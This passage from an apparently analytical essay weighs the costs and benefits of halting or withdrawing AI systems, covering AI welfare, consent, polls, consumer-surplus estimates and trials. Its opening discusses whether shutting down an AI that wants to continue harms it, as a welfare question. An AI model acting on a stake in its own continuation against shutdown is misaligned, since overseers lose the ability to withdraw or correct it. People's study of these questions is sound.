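If welfare depends on getting what one wants, a shutdown harms a system that wants to continue, even if it feels nothing. Some of the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed pointed out that some digital minds may not care about being switched off, especially if it is painless. Asking a system would not settle whether it cares, because developers can train it to say that it fears shutdown or that it does not.

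It is also unclear what a shutdown ends. Hendrycks imagines an AI that makes a thousand identical copies of itself for a task and then shuts down 999 of them. He compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. The play would be lost only if the last copy were shredded too. Copies that have run separately for long enough build up their own memories, so deleting one loses something unique. Bentham's Bulldog objects that killing a person would still be bad if an exact copy lived elsewhere. The objection is strong if each copy has its own experiences, because a copy that is shut down loses all its future ones.

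Anthropic took some precautions in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

If Hendrycks is right, storing the weights prevents most of the harm, because the model's identity survives and the company could run it again. Storing them does not preserve memories that exist only in particular conversations, unless the company keeps those too. It also does not make up for the experiences the model misses while nobody is running it. Users may also be distressed to lose a model, which harms them whether or not the model is conscious.

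Concern for AI welfare could make a halt harder to carry out, since governments and companies need to be able to shut systems down. The experts were divided on whether protecting people from AI would conflict with protecting AI systems from mistreatment, and their median answer was neutral. The conflict need not be severe when a government orders a system withdrawn, because it can also require the developer to store the model. The developer could then restore the system if researchers later find that it was conscious and had a life worth continuing.

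## Objections to deciding by total welfare

Nearly every argument so far, for or against a halt, assumes that the best policy is the one with the highest expected total welfare. Even Hendrycks's Eigenism adds up welfare, but with different weights. Many people reject this assumption because they think some ways of treating people are wrong even when they increase total welfare. Welfarists, who judge policies only by their effects on welfare, have replies to these objections. Several of the objections also count against halting AI, not only against launching it.

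### Consent

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Operating on a competent adult who has not agreed is wrong even if the operation is a good bet and goes well. A developer that launches superintelligence puts billions of people at risk, and hardly any of them have agreed to it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that this driver at least asks, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may put at risk. But the example does not test consent separately from welfare, because a welfarist would also refuse the jump. For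 someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death is an expected loss of about 146 days. Surgery without permission is a better test because it seems wrong even when the patient can expect to benefit.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism makes this complaint more precise. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time and do not add them up. Take someone with 40 years left who has no wish to live for centuries. In the running example, an immediate launch takes away 8 of those years in expectation and offers nothing they want. They could reasonably object to a principle that lets a company do this to them for other people's benefit.

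The welfarist replies that people would also die because of a halt they did not consent to. A patient with a year to live might accept almost any risk for a cure, and has not agreed to wait. If a launch has an 80% chance of giving that patient Bostrom's 1,400 years, a halt deprives them of about 1,120 expected years. If we compare objections one person at a time, the patient's objection to a halt looks far stronger than the objection to a launch from someone who stands to lose 8 years. To reject the launch, a contractualist has to add that people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved.

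Häggström accepts that medical consent does not carry over neatly to projects that affect everyone. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that informed consent requires a veto for each person, because without one people cannot opt out. But such a veto would block almost every large project, and a worldwide halt as well. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

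That still leaves open how to combine people's answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept to continue AI development, and puts his own at 2%. Suppose five people set theirs at zero, 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. If each has a veto, they never launch. If they decide by majority vote, they wait about 22 years in the running example, until the risk falls to 2%. If they use their average, 12.4%, they launch after four and a half years.

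### Killing and failing to save

In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen claimed in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". According to Fortune (2023), the manifesto describes deaths that AI could have averted, had it not been prevented from existing, as "a form of murder". Andreessen's premise, which Axios quoted in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), is that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. A writer at 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man. Another writer, in a separate article for Fortune (2023), asked who seriously wants to slow AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end.

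Andreessen is right that delay may cause deaths, since a pause on frontier training could slow medicine even if nobody intends it to. But a launch may cause deaths too, and Barnett's comparison weighed the two against each other. In the running example, the first year of delay causes up to 50 million deaths in expectation and prevents about 160 million by making extinction less likely. By this simple year-by-year count of deaths, waiting remains worthwhile for about ten years.

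Many people believe that killing is harder to justify than letting someone die, so it also matters whether causing a delay counts as killing. A company that decides not to build a cure lets people die, like a person who walks past a drowning stranger. That may be wrong, but few would call it murder. A government that bans the company's work is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, which many philosophers would count as killing. Andreessen's charge is therefore stronger against a ban than against a developer's own pause.

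It loses that force if the rescue endangers other people. Suppose the lifeguard's only boat has a one-in-five chance of exploding and killing everyone on the beach. Stopping the boat protects them, and the swimmer has no right to a rescue that puts them in such danger. A very small danger would not rule out the rescue. Ambulance drivers, for example, may speed even though they occasionally hit pedestrians.

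The distinction between killing and letting die supports the case for a halt more than Andreessen's. The developer's own system kills people if a launch goes wrong, whereas most of the people who die if a halt lasts too long will die of diseases that nobody gave them.

The welfarist answers that people lose the same years whether they are killed or allowed to die, and that governments are responsible for what they permit as well as for what they do. Someone who rejects that answer still has to decide how much worse killing is. On the simple count, the best wait rises from ten years to about 17 if each death from the launch counts twice as much as a death from natural causes, and to about 32 if it counts ten times as much.

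An AI halt can be compared to a delay in drug approval. When a regulator takes an extra year to approve a drug that works, patients die whom the drug would have saved, and usually nobody can name them. The public is quicker to blame regulators for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Officials in charge of an AI halt could have the same bias. But caution also protects lives and health. In the early 1960s an American regulator held back thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

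The comparison to a delayed drug is weaker for superintelligence than for a medical AI tool that already works. A regulator who delays a drug often has trial results showing that it helps, while nobody has shown what superintelligence would cure or how soon. Volunteers in a drug trial accept the danger for themselves, and a doctor can sometimes give an unapproved drug to a dying patient without endangering anyone else, but launching superintelligence to help the dying would expose everyone to the danger. A halt that kept a proven diagnostic system out of hospitals would be much more like delaying a drug, which is a good reason to exempt such systems.

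### Small benefits to many, grave harm to a few

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because the same person suffers and benefits. But when one person suffers so that others can benefit, the sufferer gets nothing in return.

In a well-known example from Scanlon, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station, who is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think the rescuers should do so at once, however many millions are watching.

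Deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot could raise the same problem. Suppose 500 million people use it and it contributes to 100 deaths a year, with each person losing 50 years of life, for a total of 5,000 years. If each user gains the equivalent of just over five minutes of good life a year, the benefits outweigh the deaths in total welfare.

A welfarist can reply that each user in the example has a one-in-five-million chance of dying, and that people routinely accept larger risks to drive to a restaurant. If the deaths fall at random among the users, keeping the chatbot could be in every user's interest before anyone knows who will die. That reply fails if the danger falls mainly on a few people whom the company could identify, such as users in a mental health crisis, or on people who never use the product. Even then, withdrawing the chatbot may not be the best remedy if the company can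 protect those people and keep the service running for everyone else.

Some philosophers take a middle position, in which benefits count against a harm only if they are serious enough to compare with it. Enough broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. On this view, it matters whether AI makes people richer or keeps them alive. With a utility curvature of 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction for faster growth. If extra income for people who are already comfortable cannot outweigh anyone's death, most of the case for taking that risk disappears, although income that lifts people out of severe poverty would still count. When AI also halves the death rate, the planner accepts a 29% risk, and would still accept 25% if the extra income counted for nothing.

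The separateness of persons also weakens the argument for delaying AI for the sake of all future lives. People who will never exist have no complaint about missing out on life, so someone who compares individual complaints cannot justify asking a dying patient to wait for the sake of trillions of possible descendants. They could still favor a delay to protect people alive now.

### A mistake that nobody can correct

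Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers to show before a release that the risk is small, because nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. He accepts that some risks are too small to matter, such as one in 10^30, but he does not say where the limit lies. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for one product. Yet he also distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He thinks the risk from AI development is already at least 10%, far above any limit he would accept.

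A limit on risk also has to cover the whole series of releases. Häggström warns that if every new model is allowed to carry a 2% risk of extinction, humanity will probably be extinct after a few dozen releases. The chance of survival falls below half at the 35th release.

He wrote this in August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Neither GPT-5 nor the stronger models released since have caused such a catastrophe, which is some evidence that each release carried a risk well below 10%. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems. Häggström had already attributed the safe record until then mostly to the models' limited abilities.

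People who share his concern often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has several forms. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This form rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it gives little help in choosing between a pause and a ban.

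A stricter form is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People who applied it to every decision would never cross the street. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on Rawls, therefore limits the rule to realistic threats for which nobody has reliable probabilities. He also requires that the less cautious options have unacceptable possible outcomes, and that decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.

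Extinction is an unacceptable outcome and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability, which are both reasons for precaution. But people differ in how much they care about AI's possible benefits. Someone who is healthy and content with a normal lifespan might care little about living for extra centuries, while a patient with a fatal disease cares a great deal about living longer. A halt also does not guarantee survival, because the total risk from other catastrophes grows the longer the halt lasts. Precaution therefore supports a limited pause more clearly than a lasting ban.

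Welfarists say that adding up welfare can account for both irreversible harm and unreliable probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman's model, for example, favors slower adoption because some sectors could not switch back after a disaster. Someone who thinks that risks of 2% and 50% are equally likely can use the average, 26%. In Bostrom's plain model, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, that means waiting about three years. Someone using maximin would plan for the worse case, 50%, and wait nine years. Welfarists can add that a pause is not fully reversible either, because the people who die during it cannot be brought back.

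### What the public wants

If democratic consent matters, opinion polls offer some evidence about whether people would give it. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling organization, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another US poll that month, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

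CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters in an October poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Support for a pause is high when pollsters offer no other way to make AI safer. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports results from a question that mentioned "some experts" in favor of a pause and no argument against one. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. But 73% in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people evidently favor both.

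The progressive news site Common Dreams reported a poll on a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A single question about both measures cannot show how many people would support the permanent ban alone.

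The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested how the alternative affects voters' answers by offering them the same ban against two different alternatives. The ban would prohibit building AI "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proves such systems safe. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters to weigh the danger of light regulation against the danger that strict rules might let a country like China take the lead.

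| Source | Choice offered | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | 67% for, 16% against |
| Common Dreams | The Sanders–Casar bill | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
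| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or mandatory safeguards | The same 1,007 voters | 21% ban, 66% safeguards |
| Napolitan News Service | Which is riskier, limited regulation or strict regulation that might help China lead | 1,000 registered voters, March 2026 | 43% limited, 33% strict |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when voters could choose safeguards instead. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters were objecting to a lack of rules more than asking for a ban. But the safeguards included preventing AI from evading human control, and people disagree about whether anyone can do that reliably. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Someone who doubts that such safeguards exist could therefore count much of the support for safeguards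 as potential support for a pause.

These majorities make it hard for developers to claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk. They do not show how large the risk is or whether a pause would reduce it. None of the choices in the table mentioned people who might die waiting for a cure, and a healthy majority cannot consent to a pause on their behalf. Americans also make up only about 4% of the people whose lives are at stake.

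People who care about legitimacy object that voters have a right to decide even when they are wrong. Welfarists can use the polls as evidence of what people value, and they have practical reasons to respect elections, since governments that ignore voters tend to lose their trust. But a welfarist official who was certain that the voters had made a mistake might still conclude that overruling them would increase total welfare.

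### Widening the sum, or sharing the decision

Welfarists can answer some of these objections by counting more kinds of harm. People's lives go worse if they dread a launch, resent its unfairness or hate losing control of their future. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Welfarists can also support requiring developers to get public approval before a dangerous launch, since Acemoglu and Lensman's model implies that firms left to themselves move too fast.

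How much the extra harms matter depends on the model. Suppose the loss of human control made every year after a successful launch 10% worse. In Bostrom's plain model, the best wait in the running example would grow by only 11 days, because 1,400 slightly worse years are still far better than 40. In Jones's second model, with a curvature of 2 and no change in death rates, the same loss would outweigh all the gains from 10% growth, so the planner would refuse the AI even if it carried no risk of extinction.

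Part of the objection about consent cannot be counted as a loss of welfare. If launching an AI system killed everyone instantly, nobody would be left to feel wronged, so resentment would add nothing to the harm. People who think the developer would still have wronged its victims by not asking for their consent are objecting to the act itself. A welfarist could count that injustice as bad whether or not anyone feels it, but would then be adding up more than welfare.

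Someone unsure which moral theory is right still has to decide. Suppose they give a 50% chance to the person-affecting view, 30% to the total view and 20% to a view based on consent. If they follow the most likely theory, they choose the eight-month wait from Bostrom's plain model. They could instead weight the theories by probability, but that requires a common scale for comparing them. If they use the total view's astronomical numbers without adjustment, that view will outweigh the others even at a probability of 1%, and the best wait will be close to 29 years.

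The "moral parliament" that Bostrom mentions is a way around this problem. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. In the running example, they might settle on a wait of ten years. People now alive would then expect 1,023 years of life in the plain model, about 9% less than under the plan that is best for them. The chance of a good future would be 92.1%, compared with 96.2% under the plan that is best on the total view. Delegates for people now alive might ask for more spending on medical research during the wait, and delegates for theories based on consent might ask for a public vote at the end.

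The result depends on how many seats each theory gets and what its delegates will trade. After ten years, the launch would still carry a 7% risk of killing everyone. A delegate who believes nobody may impose such a risk on people who have refused it would have no reason to accept the bargain, however much medical research it included.

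## What people gain and lose from AI systems already in use

Earlier sections mostly dealt with AI that nobody has built yet. The evidence is better for systems already in use, because researchers can ask people how much they would need to be paid to go without them, and can run trials comparing people who have them with people who don't. This evidence bears most directly on whether to withdraw existing systems.

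### What a free tool is worth

Most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so their spending is a poor guide to what they gain. Economists try to measure consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to users beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it is the average payment users would need, which was $124.50 in March 2026.

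Because users already have the tools, the economists asked them how much money they would accept to give the tools up, not how much they would pay to keep them. A student with no savings could not pay $100 to keep a chatbot but could still refuse an offer of $100 to give it up.

The best-known figure is $97 billion for the United States in 2024. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, shows how he and Brynjolfsson reached it:

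82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months = $96.8 billion

Users make up 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts their total gain at about 0.33% of US output. That is far more than the roughly $7 billion that the main developers earned from generative AI in the United States that year, according to a newspaper article by two economists quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

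The multiplication behind the $97 billion estimate for 2024 is correct, but the $98 it uses may come from a 2025 survey. Collis dates that survey to the end of 2024, while the 2026 paper gives $98 as the result for July 2025. The paper also mentions a small survey from December 2024, in which half of users would have given up AI for about 50 cents. If the later date is right, the $97 billion combines 2024 user numbers with a 2025 valuation and is probably too high for 2024.

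The total has grown since then. The July 2026 figure in the table comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which also reports that the average valuation fell slightly after March, so the number of users must have passed 122 million for the total to reach $183 billion.

| Estimate | Users | Average value per month | Median value per month | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
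| 2024, as first published | 82 million | $98 | About $3 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Over 122 million | Slightly below March | – | $183 billion |

The average is so far above the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In March 2026, half of users would have gone without it for a month for about $11 or less, while 12% refused even $500. The economists count each refusal as $500, so this 12% accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The true average could be much higher, since nobody knows how much more than $500 those people would have wanted.

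A total in dollars usually gives rich people's preferences too much weight, because rich people can turn down a given sum more easily. If utility is logarithmic, $50 matters ten times as much to someone living on $20,000 a year as to someone living on $200,000. For AI the bias may be small, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and valuation. If poor and rich users do ask for similar sums to give up AI, the poor users gain more welfare, but the dollar total doesn't show this.

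Nobody in these surveys had to go through with the deal. When Collis and other researchers valued Facebook, people who knew they might actually lose access asked for 3.5 times as much as people answering a hypothetical question. The same ratio would raise the March 2026 total for AI to about $600 billion. But one ratio from a social network is weak evidence about chatbots, and many other studies find the opposite, with people overstating how much they value things when no money is at stake.

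### Products that people use but wish nobody had

A deeper weakness of the survey question is that it asks people to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, so some of what they would lose may be their position relative to other people. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be. They offered more than 1,000 US college students real money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under different assumptions about what other students at their university would do. A negative number in the table means that students would pay for the deactivation.

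| Who deactivates the account | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | $55 | $47 |
| The user, with other participants also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Every participant on campus, as valued by users | −$24 | −$6 |
| Every participant on campus, as valued by users and nonusers | −$43 | −$9 |

By the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 per user among college students. Yet the average user would pay $24 to be rid of it if their fellow students lost it too. Users who felt this way most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. By contrast, only 5% of the students wished that a maps app did not exist. College students use social media unusually heavily, so the amounts would probably differ for other people.

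AI might be more like maps or more like TikTok, depending on what people use it for. In the closest test, which concerns homework, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child (*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*). Parents were willing to pay over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

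The researchers also told some of the parents about a field experiment in Turkey, in which high school students with unrestricted access to AI did 17% worse in math once they lost it. The news made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but barely changed how much they were willing to pay. However, 57% of the parents who heard about the result would have preferred a world in which no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

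This is good evidence of a trap in education, where students compete for grades and places, though the parents only said they preferred a ban and did not have to pay for one. It is hardly evidence about uses such as asking a chatbot to explain a tax letter, which leave nonusers no worse off. Part of the $183 billion probably reflects fear of falling behind, and people would lose less than that part suggests if everyone lost access. Nobody has run the campus experiment for AI chatbots, so we don't know how much to correct the figure.

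AI use that benefits individuals could also reduce social welfare as AI-written text fills the internet. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which each person gains by using AI, but later AI systems get worse because developers train them on the output of earlier ones. The model does not measure any loss so far.

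### Medicine

Trials avoid some of these problems because they measure what happens to people rather than what people say a product is worth to them. In one of the largest, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast cancer screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022, and excluded 19 from the analysis.

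Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

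Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, and those without it detected 73.8%. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so false alarms were no more common with AI.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not more than 20% worse. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

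*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds results from earlier reports on the same trial. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. That is 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumors that doctors could now treat early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so the proportions are unknown.

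The clearest benefit is the time radiologists save, especially where there are too few of them. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* reports that the radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, so the saving may be smaller where radiologists are less experienced.

Withdrawing AI from colonoscopy could leave patients worse off than if their doctors had never used it, a harm that a simple comparison of care with and without AI would miss. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors working without AI found such growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using it routinely, but in only 22.4% afterward. That study compared results over time and was not a randomized trial, so something other than AI may explain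 the fall.

The evidence for chatbots in medicine is less encouraging. In Kenya, 16 clinics tested a language-model system that checks clinicians' decisions during appointments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The newer trial, with more than 9,600 patients, again found better decisions but no significant change in short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others, ReachMD reports. So few patients did badly that a trial would need more than 100,000 people to detect a modest improvement, according to Epocrates. The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

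In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 20% of Americans said they had used AI for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, people who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right action in under 44%, no better than people who used ordinary sources such as a web search.

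The chatbots in that study ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Developers have since released much better models, but these might not solve the whole problem. In a trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, but doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely above the 74% scored by doctors without it.

### Work and learning

In early 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran one of the largest workplace trials of AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave about half of 5,940 fairly new customer service agents an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, saving about five seconds per chat. Their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

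Customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days when agents used the AI assistant, so it made the service more pleasant without solving more problems. The weaker agents improved most. Agents who had been in the top fifth before the trial received lower ratings, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. These agents spent longer away in other chats when they used AI, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that already worked.

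AI's effect on programmers' speed has become harder to measure as the tools have improved. In early 2025, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When ten of them took part again later that year, tasks took 18% less time with AI, although the data were also consistent with a slight slowdown. METR considers this later result unreliable because many developers now refuse to join a study in which they must do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without it.

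Some developers turned down METR's offer of $50 an hour, for work they had chosen themselves, to avoid losing AI for part of the time. Their refusal is evidence that they value AI, and unlike the survey answers, it meant giving up pay. But it shows only that they like working with AI, which is a benefit to them even if AI makes them no faster.

AI can help students learn, but it can also let them avoid learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI then scored 63.5% on a test without it, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the AI group was still about four percentage points ahead.

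The gains lasted for students who had used AI to explain ideas. They faded for those who had asked it to write the essay, but only 9% of AI users did this, and weaker or less interested students may have been more likely to do so. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) also reports gains on average, but people who were poor at questioning and checking the AI gained little or did worse.

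Differences between the studies may help explain why these results differ from the Turkish one. On average, the American students spent as long learning with AI as without it, and they knew a test was coming. The Turkish students had access for longer and could get answers to their practice problems. A version of the Turkish tool that gave hints instead of answers did little or no lasting harm. A Brookings report that Fortune (2026) quotes concluded that, for children, the risks of generative AI in education currently "overshadow its benefits". That was an overall judgment, not the result of a trial, and the Turkish experiment suggests that much of the harm could be removed by changing the tool rather than withdrawing it.

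### Mental health, jobs, misuse and energy

In a poll reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten American adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose 11 percentage points to close to half, the largest increase in any age group (Gallup, 2026). These are opinions about AI as a whole, and the evidence for particular harms varies widely.

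The most serious allegation is that chatbots have contributed to suicides, and several families have sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI on these grounds. Courts can examine individual deaths, but these cases cannot show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent overall. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found help, so the figure indicates how many vulnerable people a bad response could reach but not how many people chatbots have harmed.

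Researchers have studied dependence more carefully. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers had randomly assigned the style of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but not how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. In another trial that year, 210 adults who had mental health problems or were at risk of them either used a therapy chatbot or went on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell further among those who used the chatbot, but a general-purpose chatbot may not work as well.

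According to the poll in Semafor, nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. In August 2025, economists at Stanford found in payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The decline remained after they accounted for problems at particular companies. But occupations were not exposed to AI at random, and higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom also hurt software and similar jobs. A study of 25,000 Danish workers found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. AI's share of the American decline is therefore still in dispute.

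Even when AI clearly caused a job loss, society does not lose the worker's whole salary, because the money the company saves goes to its owners or customers. But total welfare can still fall. Suppose a worker's income falls from $50,000 to $25,000 for a year, and the other $25,000 goes to someone who earns $100,000. With log utility, the worker loses about three times as much welfare as the other person gains. Unemployed people also lose status, routine and confidence, which this calculation leaves out.

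The evidence on misuse consists mostly of individual cases. In 2024, criminals used faked video of a company's executives to trick an employee in Hong Kong into sending them about $25 million. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Adding up such cases would not give the harm AI causes, because many go unreported, some criminals would have succeeded without AI, and defenders use it too.

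Energy use is the easiest harm to measure. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. Google said in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, someone who made 100 requests a day would use about 9 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs an American household less than $2. Pollution adds to the cost, but for ordinary chatbot use the total is tiny compared with the value users place on chatbots, which averages over $100 a month. Google's figure leaves out training, and AI agents that work for hours use far more energy. Households near new data centers may pay higher electricity prices whether or not they use AI.

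### From one chatbot to superintelligence

Evidence of this kind is often enough to decide whether to withdraw a particular system. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million American users who could switch to a rival, and each would lose the equivalent of $5 a month by doing so. Withdrawing it would cost them $1.2 billion a year. At $10 million a life, withdrawal would be worthwhile if it saved more than 120 lives a year. If users had no alternative and each lost the full $124.50 a month, the threshold would be about 3,000 lives a year.

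The availability of substitutes therefore matters more than the total value of AI. Users in the March 2026 survey had an average of 2.6 different AI products, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. This suggests that most people could replace a single chatbot fairly easily. But the replacement might also cause some of the same deaths, so the number of lives saved is only the difference in deaths between the two products. Someone who rejects adding up small benefits across many people would set a lower threshold, but would need the same evidence about deaths.

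People would keep the $183 billion and the benefits of AI in breast screening during a pause on frontier training, but they would miss out on better models. The surveys give a rough idea of what those improvements are worth to users. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average monthly valuation rose by $26.50. If better models caused the whole increase, a pause during those months would have cost the 115 million users about $37 billion a year, or roughly $110 for each American. Some of the increase probably came from people finding new uses for models they already had.

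The $110 is tiny compared with the $200,000 that the first year's added safety is worth to an average American in the running example. But the example assumes a 20% starting risk, which no study of chatbots can confirm or refute. The $110 also omits the benefits that matter most to people who want to go faster, such as cures for diseases that today's systems cannot treat. A trial in which AI-designed drugs lengthened patients' lives would strengthen their case, but it would not show how much more a superintelligence could achieve or how likely it would be to kill people.

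## What happened when AI systems or their training were stopped

Governments and companies have sometimes withdrawn AI systems or stopped training them. The results give some idea of what is lost in a halt, whereas surveys about giving up AI ask people to imagine the loss. The best-measured case is Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which is also one of the oldest.

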